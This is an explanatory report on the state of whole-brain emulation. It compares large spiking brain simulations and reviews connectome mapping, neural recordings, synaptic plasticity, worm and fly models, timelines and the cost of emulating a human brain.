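| Fudan Digital Brain (2022) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion (disputed below) | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 | One person's brain scans |
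| Fugaku mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 | Allen Institute mouse data |
| Macaque visual areas (2025) | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 | Macaque data |
| Leonardo benchmark (2025) | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | Given only in a graph | Random |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not given | Brain scans |

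A 2014 benchmark on the K computer, Japan's leading supercomputer of the 2010s, took 41 minutes to simulate one second. The 2019 cortex model had more than twice as many synapses and used fewer nodes, but it ran nearly eight times faster. This is probably partly because it linked neurons according to the distance between them. When each processor handles its own patch of the cortical sheet, most spikes in such a model travel only a short way. In a random network, spikes may have to travel farther because any neuron may connect to any other.

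Neuron counts can be misleading, as the cerebellum run shows. The model has 36 times as many neurons as the 2014 benchmark and ran six times faster on the same number of nodes. But according to Lu and colleagues, cerebellar neurons average only about 85 synapses each, so the whole model has about 6 trillion, roughly half the benchmark's total. The cerebellum's wiring is also regular and repetitive. In 2019 a smaller machine, Shoubu, simulated a cat-sized cerebellum of a billion neurons slightly faster than real time.

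The Japanese research institute RIKEN later reported a model of the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum with 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses. The model reproduced the beta and gamma rhythms of a resting brain. RIKEN calls this the world's first human-scale simulation, although the model has about half as many neurons as a human brain.

### Fudan's Digital Brain

Schons used the Digital Brain as his example of a human-scale model that fills about 14,000 GPUs. Lu, Du and colleagues built it from MRI scans of one of the team, as described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). They gave each small cube of tissue neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They took the connection probabilities between cubes from a type of scan that traces nerve fibres but does not show which end of a fibre sends and which receives.

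Published neuron counts for the model differ. Golosio and colleagues give "up to 10^10" neurons, but this is probably only an order of magnitude, like their figure for the human cortex. Feng and colleagues give 86 billion, as do Wang and Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories in an independent commentary, *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (2024). A much lower figure, 200 million, is for a reduced version that the Fudan team used to fit the model to brain scans. The full run had 86 billion neurons, but 69 billion of them were in the cerebellum, where each had only 100 inputs.

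The synapse count is more doubtful. Neurons outside the cerebellum had 1,000 inputs each on average. Multiplying the inputs by the neurons in each region gives

(16.33 + 0.64 + 0.05) billion × 1,000 + 68.98 billion × 100 ≈ 23.9 trillion,

which is exactly half of the published 47.8 trillion. The model has four types of synaptic receptor, two excitatory and two inhibitory. If each connection acts through both receptors of its kind and the team counted the receptors separately, that would explain the doubling. The number of connections between neurons would then be about 24 trillion. Even this is a tight fit for the hardware. The GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or 224 terabytes in total, which leaves fewer than ten bytes per connection. Golosio and colleagues note that the Digital Brain does not store individual synapses.

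The simulation took 65 times as long as real time when neurons fired about 7 times per second, 79 times as long at 15 and 119 times as long at 30. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time therefore applies to the highest of these firing rates. A fourfold rise in firing less than doubled the computing time, which suggests that much of the computation is needed at every step even when few neurons fire.

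The team checked the program's accuracy by inserting a small test network and running the same network separately on an ordinary processor. The spike times matched to the millisecond. They also compared their 1-millisecond time step with one a thousand times finer and found voltage errors of around 5% after one simulated second. The team considered this acceptable for comparison with fMRI, which measures blood oxygen in the brain every 0.8 seconds. The errors grow in longer runs, so they would be harder to accept in a model meant to behave like a person for a day.

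The main test against biology compared the model's activity with fMRI recordings of the same person at rest. The average correlation across the brain was 0.93, but the team had tuned the strengths of the model's synapses, cube by cube, to match those same recordings. The correlation therefore shows that the model is flexible enough to reproduce the recordings, but it is little evidence that the model could predict new ones.

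The test also depends little on the model's size. The team tuned the version with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and found that larger networks built with the same settings gave highly consistent fMRI signals. If a network with 1/430 of the neurons matches the scan about as well as the full model, researchers cannot tell from the scan whether the other 85.8 billion neurons behave anything like those in a brain.

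### CerebroSim

The largest simulation by synapse count is CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University ran on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. LineShine entered the TOP500 (2026) ranking in first place in June 2026. The model has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which is at the low end of the usual range for a human brain. Its wiring, like the Digital Brain's, comes from MRI.

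The simulation scaled well, keeping 91% efficiency as the team enlarged the model and the machine together (weak scaling) from 144 nodes to 18,432. When the team ran the full model on four times as many nodes (strong scaling), it kept 94% efficiency, so the model ran nearly four times faster. The main computation in the largest weak-scaling runs took about 2,900 seconds, but Feng and colleagues do not give a real-time factor, so the speed is hard to compare with Fudan's.

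The program sustained 24.4 petaFLOP/s, or 1.1% of the nodes' combined peak of about 2,200 petaFLOP/s. One would expect such low use of the processors' arithmetic capacity if moving data is the main bottleneck.

CerebroSim's biological results are weaker than its engineering. Feng and colleagues simulated a normal brain and an epileptic one, then plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from one region. The epileptic network fired more irregularly and in clusters, but they judged this from the plots and did not compare it quantitatively with recordings from patients. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and real fMRI signals. Since both human-scale models get their wiring from similar scans, this mismatch suggests that the Digital Brain's close match to fMRI comes more from the tuning than from its size or anatomy.

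### A mouse cortex in much finer detail

In 2025, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran a very different kind of model, a simulation of the whole mouse cortex with about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions. The team, led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute and Tadashi Yamazaki of Japan's University of Electro-Communications, based the cells and wiring on the Allen Institute's databases of mouse cell types and connections. The University of Electro-Communications' press release, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), rounds the number of neurons up to almost ten million.

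Each neuron in the model is a branching tree with hundreds of compartments, so the simulation needs a lot of hardware. It used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, and each node handled only about 62 neurons, compared with about 25 million for each four-GPU node in the Fudan cluster. The mouse model still ran at a reasonable speed, taking no more than 32 seconds for each simulated second, according to GeekWire.

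These figures allow a rough check of the previous section's estimate that a human brain with detailed neurons would need 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s. Feng and colleagues quote an estimated 7.31 petaFLOP/s for the mouse run. If that speed applied throughout the 32 seconds, each simulated second took about 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. At that rate, simulating the 16 billion neurons of a human cortex in real time would need 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, and simulating all 86 billion in the brain would need 2 × 10^21, both within the earlier range. Human neurons are larger than mouse neurons, which would raise the figure, while most cerebellar neurons are small and simple, which would lower it.

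However, these figures include only the arithmetic the program performed. The mouse run reached about 2% of the peak speed of the nodes it used. At the same efficiency, simulating a human cortex at this level of detail would need about 1,800 machines the size of Fugaku, and would still run up to 32 times slower than real time.

The extra detail has so far produced little evidence about how the model compares with a living mouse. The Allen Institute's announcement, by Dueweke (2025), describes a cortex in its resting state, and Yamazaki calls the work "only the first step". According to a news report, *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*, the model lacks plasticity, detailed sensory input and the chemicals that modulate brain activity.

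### The planned cortex simulation on JUPITER

Headlines about simulating a human brain on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer, seem to stem from work by Golosio and colleagues. They developed a faster way to set up very large networks on GPUs while still storing every synapse. Their largest run was on Leonardo, an older machine in Italy, and they did not simulate a network the size of a human brain.

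When a neuron on one GPU has targets on another, the receiving GPU keeps a stand-in for that neuron, with a list of its local targets. The sender transmits only the stand-in's position in a table, and the receiver handles the spike as if it had started there. An earlier version of the software built the connections on the main processor and then copied them to the GPUs, which was slow. In the new version, both GPUs generate the same random numbers from a shared seed, so they can build the matching tables they need without exchanging messages.

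Golosio and colleagues tested the method on two networks. One was a model of 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex, with each area represented by a square millimetre of tissue. On 32 GPUs, the new method cut the time to build the network from 686 seconds to 56. The simulation then ran about 15 times slower than real time, hardly faster than before. The team checked the code by comparing its spike patterns with those from the previous version of their software, but this doesn't test whether the model is biologically accurate.

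The second network was a benchmark with no anatomy. Each neuron received 11,250 inputs from randomly chosen neurons and fired about eight times per second. The largest version had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses and ran on 1,024 GPUs, the most the computing centre's rules allowed.

Every larger figure in the paper is an extrapolation. To estimate what a bigger machine could hold, the team had four processes build their shares of a larger network without building the rest. These tests measured the memory and construction time the full network would need, but not how fast it would run, because no neurons fired.

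On this basis, Golosio and colleagues estimate that the whole of Leonardo could hold 3.5 × 10^13 connections, or about 10% of those in the human cortex. This implies about 3.5 × 10^14 connections in the full cortex. For JUPITER they project 2 × 10^10 neurons and 10^14 synapses, which they describe as the same order of magnitude as the cortex. That is fair as an order-of-magnitude comparison, but by their figures the model would have less than a third of the cortex's synapses. Each neuron would have 5,000 inputs on average, fewer than half as many as in the benchmark.

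As of December 2026, there appears to be no published report of a run of a network of this size on JUPITER. The paper describes no such run, although Futurism reported that the team had already demonstrated that the machine could run one. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, an overview from June 2026, describes a different brain research project, which used 4,096 of JUPITER's chips to train an AI model on images of 21 post-mortem brains. That model maps the structure of brain tissue and does not simulate spikes.

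### Neuromorphic machines

Ordinary supercomputers handle spikes inefficiently, so several groups have built neuromorphic chips, which are designed for spiking networks. Like event-driven software, these chips do most of their work only when a spike arrives, and they are meant to run in real time on very little power.

The largest neuromorphic machines can still hold far fewer neurons and synapses than a human brain has. In August 2025, Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, which has room for more than 2 billion neurons and 100 billion synapses. The neuron count is close to that of some monkeys, but there are only about 50 synapses per neuron, compared with thousands in a real cortex. By synapse count, Darwin Monkey is closer to the Fugaku mouse cortex than to any of the human-scale runs. These figures also describe the machine's capacity and don't show that it has run a monkey brain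 model of that size.

Jülich has installed a neuromorphic machine called JUBIS alongside JUPITER. Peddie (2026), in *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, reports that it has 656,640 processing cores based on the SpiNNaker2 design. Its maker is moving from neuromorphic computing into running AI models, so brain simulation will be only one use for such hardware. Neuroscientists still need conventional simulations to check JUBIS against, and EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* describes NEST, a widely used simulation program, as a reference for the Jülich system.

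Researchers disagree about how much neuromorphic chips will help at human scale. Lu and colleagues argue that existing machines are too small and that the brain's uneven long-range connections would cause them problems too. Wang and Aimone think the chips may become more attractive than GPUs as models grow more varied, because GPUs work best when every neuron is the same.

### Capacity and behaviour

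Memory is no longer the obstacle it was for a basic model. LineShine has about 13 petabytes, though only 1.5 petabytes is fast memory. IBM's 2009 cat-scale run had 144 terabytes for 8.9 trillion synapses, or about 16 bytes each. At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would take 1.6 petabytes, so LineShine could store a network the size of CerebroSim in full, with synapses that could change. A quadrillion synapses, the top of the usual range, would need 16 petabytes and not quite fit.

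Wang and Aimone conclude from the Digital Brain that today's largest machines are roughly big enough to model every synapse in a human brain. They reason that the run covered about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of an exascale machine's speed. The synapse estimate seems somewhat generous, because they put the brain's total at 10^15, which makes 47.8 trillion synapses nearer a twentieth and 23.9 trillion about a fortieth. Their conclusion also applies only to simple neurons and fixed synapses. They expect simulating learning and branching neurons to take much more computation, perhaps until neurons need more computation than synapses.

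The slow speed of these models is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to study their behaviour over time. Learning and many of the illnesses that neuroscientists hope to study develop over seconds to months. Wang and Aimone therefore argue that brain simulations should ideally run much faster than real time.

The human-scale models have no senses or body, so none of the runs could have shown much behaviour at any speed. Random background input keeps the neurons firing in both the Digital Brain and CerebroSim, which usually produces resting activity.

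The closest thing to a behavioural test is a picture-rating experiment with the Digital Brain. The person whose scans the team had used looked at 30 pictures in an fMRI scanner and rated how pleasant each one was. The team then adjusted the input to the model's visual area until the activity there matched the recording from the person's visual area, without giving the model the pictures themselves, and simulated how the signal spread. Across the whole brain, the correlation between simulated and real activity averaged 0.53, with a low of 0.35 in the brainstem.

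Because the model did not produce ratings either, the team worked out a formula linking the person's real brain activity to their ratings, then applied it to the simulated activity. The predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.575 with the real ones, which accounts for about a third of the variation. This is some evidence that the model passes signals between regions in a partly realistic way. But the model's input came from a recording of the person's brain. A working emulation would have to take in a picture it had never seen and rate it as that person would, without such a recording or a formula fitted to the person's answers.

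## What is missing besides computing power?

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. According to Schons's 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. If computing power were the main obstacle to emulation, someone would probably have emulated the worm by now. Nobody has, so forecasts based on hardware alone must leave out something important.

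In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom named computing power and large scanning facilities as the most likely constraints on emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data the main constraint. Even a simple model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers, such as the strength of each synapse and the time the cell takes to recover after a spike. To set them, modellers need to know how the neurons connect, what they do in a living animal and how experience changes them. They have only fragments of this information for mammals.

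### Wiring

To make a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and software traces every neuron from one slice to the next. The software sometimes splits one neuron into several or merges two into one, so human proofreaders have to find and correct these errors.

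The cubic millimetre of cortex mentioned earlier, which was removed during epilepsy surgery, is the largest human sample mapped this way. It contains about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the images take up 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain at similar resolution would take up about 2 million petabytes. The first release included only 104 proofread cells, and experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading the brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work by 150 million people.

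Complete wiring maps of the brain exist only for much smaller animals. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. With more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest finished map by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* by Januszewski and Jain (2026) of Google Research, which helped to trace the neurons. The partnership behind the map lasted a decade. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the fly map.

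Tracing is getting much faster, though. Google's PATHFINDER software checks whether joining two fragments would give a neuron a realistic shape, and Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Reducing the estimate above by that factor would still leave nearly 2 million person-years of work. A human connectome therefore needs almost complete automation, which many of the experts Schons consulted expect fairly soon.

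Modellers also need information about a neuron's molecules, such as the receptors that determine how a synapse responds. Electron microscopes show the neuron's shape but very little of this. Expansion microscopy may solve the problem. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that expands it up to about twentyfold in each direction, which lets ordinary light microscopes resolve synapses. They can also stain particular proteins in different colours. The research organisation E11 Bio labels individual neurons with combinations of 18 added proteins, so that software can recognise pieces of the same cell even across a gap. In a test on mouse tissue, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than labelling with a single colour.

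Even a perfect wiring map would not show exactly how signals travel. In one worm experiment, researchers used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Wiring also varies between individuals. Two worms of the same age and sex can differ in up to 40–50% of their synaptic connections. Since both still show typical worm behaviour, a generic emulation may not need every connection to be right. An emulation of a particular person probably needs much more accuracy, because some of the differences between people's wiring may store their memories.

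### Recorded activity

No one has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. The table shows some of the best recordings that Zanichelli and colleagues list.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | About 150 | 1.7 |
| Larval zebrafish, widest coverage | 100,000 | More than 70,000 | About 1 |
| Larval zebrafish, fastest large recording | 100,000 | 25,000–33,000 | More than 200 |
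| Mouse | 70 million | Up to 1 million | 2 |
| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | Fast enough for single spikes |

The recordings with the widest coverage use proteins that glow when calcium enters an active neuron. The glow changes too slowly to separate spikes that come close together. Proteins that respond directly to voltage are faster but give a weaker signal, and the fast zebrafish recording in the table comes from a single fish. Electrodes can pick up individual spikes, but only from nearby neurons, and inserting the electrodes damages tissue.

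The size of mammalian brains also makes them hard to record. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, which puts most of a mouse's brain out of reach. Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect any foreseeable technology to record all of a mouse's neurons at a useful speed. Schons calculates that sampling every human neuron 200 times per second would produce 17.2 trillion measurements per second. That is more than eight million times the rate of the mouse recording in the table, which produces about 2 million per second.

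There are also too few recordings from small animals to train models that predict neural activity for long. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, from how quickly errors fell as data increased, that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. These models were not constrained by a wiring map, and adding one might greatly reduce the data needed.

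Different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties can produce the same activity, so a model can match a passive recording even if it has the wrong combination. To tell the combinations apart, researchers need to switch particular neurons on or off and see what changes. They can do this in worms, flies and mice by genetically modifying neurons to respond to light, but this method is not currently viable in living people.

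For a human brain, modellers will therefore have to infer much of what neurons do from their structure and molecules, as the Allen Institute also says. Researchers plan to learn the relationship between structure and activity in small animals, where they can measure both, and then apply it to mammals. A collaboration between Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google has come closest to collecting the right data. It recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish for about two hours while the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. A preliminary version of the combined dataset is now public. It is not yet known whether a relationship learned from a larval fish will hold in human cortex.

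### How synapses change

A brain model needs one rule for how neurons respond from moment to moment and another for how their connections change. If x is the activity of all the neurons, w the strengths of their synapses and I the input from the senses, the two rules are

dx/dt = F(x, w, I)

dw/dt = G(x, w, c),

where c stands for chemical signals such as dopamine. (Real synapses also appear and disappear, which this leaves out.) Neuroscientists have equations for F that work well for many types of cell. They know much less about G, and most large models simply set it to zero.

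With G at zero, an experience can leave a trace only in x, the activity. That is enough to keep a phone number in mind for a few seconds, but once the activity fades, the model is in the same state as if nothing had happened. Such an emulation might have every memory and skill the original had on the day of the scan, yet be unable to add to them.

Language models can use new information in a conversation while their weights stay fixed, because their software keeps the earlier text available at every step. A brain model with fixed synapses has no comparable record of what happened to it.

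Measuring G is difficult because synapses change on timescales from less than a second to weeks, and the slower changes depend on chemistry that most models omit. For example, a larval zebrafish gradually stops startling at a repeated harmless stimulus, and the long-lasting form of this learning requires its cells to make new proteins. The imaging methods that reveal every synapse also destroy the tissue, so researchers can image each brain only once and can't track how its synapses change.

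Some progress is possible even with a single snapshot. A team led by Columbia University mapped part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, which learns to predict some of its own sensory input, and combined the map with other data to model how the circuit learns. Januszewski and Jain, whose group contributed to the mapping, call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. The model covers one specialised circuit, so it is a long way from explaining how a person remembers a conversation.

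Small errors in G could matter a lot over time. Each change to a synapse alters later activity, which drives further changes. A model might therefore match a brain closely for ten seconds but behave quite differently after a simulated week, and a short test would not reveal the problem.

### Worm models after forty years

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm with a nervous system, muscles and a body in fluid. It can crawl in a basic way. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but no sensory information comes back, so the worm can't react to its surroundings.

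BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds that feedback. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical attractant. Removing either the synapses or the direct electrical junctions between neurons disrupts the model's activity and impairs forward movement.

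BAAIWorm still relies heavily on guesses. Its builders checked only five neurons against direct electrical recordings and assigned properties to the rest according to their function. They then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. The model leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and, like every other worm simulation so far, omits neuropeptides, a large family of signalling molecules. It also does not reproduce the ability of real worms to learn to associate a smell with food or harm.

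Schons thinks critics of emulation give the worm too much weight. The worm is small but unusually hard to record, because its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second as it crawls. Most of its neurons are not thought to fire spikes, so methods developed for mammals often don't apply. Few people have worked on the problem either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind. These are good reasons not to treat the worm as proof that emulation is impossible, but it still shows that a connectome and ample computing power are not enough to produce an emulation.

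### What fly models predicted

Evidence from fruit flies is more encouraging. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses from the connectome of a female fly's brain. They used simple spiking point neurons and set the strength of each connection according to its number of synapses. They used earlier predictions of each neuron's chemical transmitter to determine whether it should excite or inhibit its targets.

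The only number left to fit was how strongly a single synapse affects the receiving neuron. The team chose a value that gave the right response in one known pathway. When the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times per second, a motor neuron that helps extend its mouthparts had to fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

The team then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, mainly on feeding and grooming. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. It also predicted that one group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, a new finding. The model had only one adjustable number, so the team had little scope to fit it to the experimental results. This makes its success much more persuasive than the Digital Brain's close match to the scans used to tune it.

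However, the test covered only a small part of what a fly does. Neurons in the model stay silent unless stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. Schons points out that this silence kept the rest of the brain from interfering with the feeding response. The model also doesn't learn, lacks electrical junctions between neurons and represents chemicals such as dopamine only crudely. Feeding and grooming are among the best-understood fly behaviours, and wiring may reveal more about them than about courtship or navigation. Nobody had yet simulated a whole fly brain with its normal background activity when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report.

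Another 2024 study, by Lappalainen and colleagues, suggests how modellers might manage without recordings. They built a network from the wiring of the fly's visual system, about 45,000 neurons, and trained the unknown properties of each cell type until the network could detect motion in video clips. Although the team used no neural recordings in training, the model neurons developed some of the same properties as real ones, such as responding to movement in a particular direction. The method works only if modellers know what a circuit is for, and they have only a vague idea of this for much of the human cortex.

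The 2026 male map should allow better tests because it includes the nerve cord, which controls the legs and wings. A model can now follow signals from the eyes to the motor neurons that drive the muscles within one animal. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), an earlier preprint on the male map, sorted the neurons into 11,691 types, so modellers could fit one set of properties per type instead of one per neuron. *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* (Neuroscience News) reported that another team published a map of a complete female nervous system in June 2026, which researchers can compare with the male's. But neither map directly measures how strong the synapses are or how they change with experience.

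### Company demonstrations and viral videos

In early March 2026, a cofounder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems posted a video of a simulated fly moving around a virtual world, controlled by a brain model. Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, according to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation. Eon had added a body and an environment to an existing brain model of the kind Shiu built. The critique *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objected that the company had released a video before any data, and that the brain model seemed to have no nerve cord to control the body through.

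Two weeks later, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington showed why such a video is weak evidence. The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* describes how the team connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained the combination. The worm network learned to control the fly. Fly-like movement therefore doesn't show that a brain model is accurate, because training can produce it even with the wrong animal's connectome.

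The same thing happened on a larger scale after the release of the male fly map in September. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reported that within days, programmers had trained networks based on the map to play Doom and Super Mario 64. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked into the demonstrations whose source he could find, and in most of them the simulated fly did not really turn what it sensed into movement (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). The creator of the Beat Saber video, for instance, said that the network had overtrained on one song, did not generalise to others and made little use of its visual input.

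Shiu's study is better evidence than any of these videos, even though it had no simulated body, because experiments on living flies could have disproved its specific predictions about neurons. Carboncopies has called for agreed success criteria before anyone claims an emulation, which seems sensible because videos can easily mislead.

### Current timelines

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a larval zebrafish, between about 2029 and 2034. If that works, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic and allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which could push human emulation to the end of the century. The estimates assume far more funding than the field has now.

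The mouse date looks especially ambitious. The largest American programme for mapping mouse brains aims to scan about a thirtieth of a brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map, or connectome, by 2033. Modellers would then have only a few years to turn the first mouse connectome into a working emulation, and they would have no recordings from most of the mouse's neurons.

Schons's estimate and the Allen Institute's May 2026 estimate of "a few decades" for a human emulation mostly reflect the judgement of one group of specialists, so the second does not independently support the first. The institute's article describes the report that Schons led and the institute's own Anton Arkhipov co-wrote, and it repeats the three-to-eight-year range for small animals.

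Schons's optimistic date is close to the mid-century one in the 2008 roadmap, but his relies on better data, while the roadmap's relied on faster computers.

All these dates are for a generic human brain. Schons expects modellers to combine data from many individuals, so the first human emulation would not have any particular person's memories or personality. An organisation that wanted to copy a specific expert would have to wait longer.

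### How much could AI speed this up?

These timelines could prove far too long if advanced AI speeds up the research. Software already does most of the tracing that once took people years. AI might finish automating that work, learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, and design experiments that distinguish good models from bad ones. If a shortage of skilled researchers is what slows the field, millions of AI researchers could end that shortage.

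Schons doubts that the gains would multiply across the whole process, because it has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. If 90% of the time goes on software, analysis and planning, and AI reduces that to nothing, the remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so the project runs at most ten times faster. But that would still turn two decades into two years, so physical work could limit the speed-up and still leave a very short timeline.

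How short depends mainly on these steps:

- **Learning how synapses change.** Researchers would probably need to grow neurons, stimulate them in controlled ways and measure the results. Human neurons grown from stem cells take roughly one to three months to mature. Detailed molecular simulations might replace some of these experiments, but someone would have to check them against real cells.
- **Testing the process on an animal.** Scanning destroys the brain. If researchers discovered afterwards that they had failed to stain an important protein, they could not go back for it. They would therefore want to scan and emulate at least one mouse first, and watch the emulation for long enough to see whether it learns normally.
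- **Preparing a human brain.** Preserving, swelling and staining the tissue takes several weeks, because chemicals need time to spread through it.
- **Imaging it.** One team that used expansion microscopy imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, at a resolution fine enough to trace neurons. At that speed, a human brain would take a single microscope about 900,000 years. Another microscope collects data 56 times faster but at too low a resolution. If engineers could combine the speed of one with the resolution of the other, finishing in a year would still take about 16,000 microscopes.

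Most of these steps have to happen in order. Even with AI much more capable than any human scientist, they would take around six months if everything worked the first time, and more than a year seems more likely. More or better microscopes would speed up the imaging, but they would do little to shorten the time cells take to grow or the weeks spent observing whether an emulated mouse learns as a real one does.

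## Which organisations could pay for a human brain emulation?

Running a finished human emulation would take roughly 20,000 AI chips, and at least five AI companies already use many times that number. Producing one would be much more expensive, because someone would first have to map a brain and learn how its neurons and synapses behave. That would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. A few companies and governments could afford this, but current funding for emulation is a tiny fraction of that amount.

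### Running one copy

The changing state of a human-scale model takes up 1 to 3 petabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so the number of chips needed to hold the model is

1,000,000 to 3,000,000 GB ÷ 80 GB = 12,500 to 37,500.

Schons gives a figure of 20,000 GPUs. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so 20,000 would cost $40,000 an hour, or $350 million for a year of continuous running. The full range for the hourly cost is $25,000 to $75,000.

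Buying the chips would cost about as much as two years' rent. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study by the research group Epoch AI, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, its hardware cost $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power. A machine a tenth of that size would cost $700 million and draw 30 megawatts, about 1.5 million times as much power as a human brain.

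An emulation that could form long-term memories would need more chips, because plasticity roughly doubles the data stored for each synapse. The total would be about 3 to 5 petabytes, enough to fill the memory of 37,500 to 62,500 H100s. Storing most numbers in 16 bits and deleting the weakest half or more of the synapses might reduce this to between 10,000 and 40,000 chips. Many synapses are very weak, so deleting them might do little harm, but nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model.

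The estimate of 20,000 chips also depends on efficient software. A conventional program has to read 1 to 3 × 10^19 bytes per second to run in real time. An H100 can read about 3 × 10^12, so the program would need 3 to 10 million chips, costing $7 million to $20 million an hour. Event-driven software avoids most of this reading, but nobody has shown that it can run a human-scale model in real time with synapses that learn.

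If the emulation ran slowly, the cost of each simulated hour would rise in proportion. At the speed of Fudan's Digital Brain, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, a simulated hour would cost $2.6 million to $4.8 million instead of $40,000.

### Mapping a brain

The most detailed costing of a mammalian connectome is for a mouse. *Scaling up connectomics*, a report from the British medical research charity Wellcome, considered how to map a whole mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons, it estimated that imaging would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion because it would take about 100,000 person-years. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts the Wellcome figures and includes $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the neurons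 by computer.

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. At the same pace, imaging it would take 240,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a similar estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes working for a decade. If each microscope lasted four years and cost $2 million, the microscopes alone would cost about $120 billion. Microscope prices range from $0.5 million to $10 million, so this total is only a rough guide. Scaling up Wellcome's whole imaging budget instead gives $480 billion to $720 billion.

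Expansion microscopy could be far cheaper. The faster of the two microscopes described in the previous section costs $175,000 to $250,000. If a version with enough resolution cost the same, the 16,000 needed to scan a human brain in a year would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. Spreading the scan over four years would cut the number of microscopes to 4,000 and their cost to $1 billion or less. Processing the tissue would also take 1,000 to 2,000 person-years. If one round of staining did not show enough proteins, technicians would have to stain and image the brain again, and the cost would rise roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

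Storage could cost more than the microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that electron microscope images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (billions of terabytes). At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost roughly $500 billion to $700 billion a year. One program can compress such images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the cost to between $4 billion and $5 billion a year. Payne suggests processing images as they arrive, so that they don't all have to be stored.

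Proofreading a whole human brain by hand would be unaffordable. Wellcome's figures imply a cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. Even with Google's PATHFINDER software, a human brain would need nearly 2 million person-years of proofreading, which would cost $130 billion to $400 billion at that rate.

The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and Schons estimates that proofreading one costs about $1,000. Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion.

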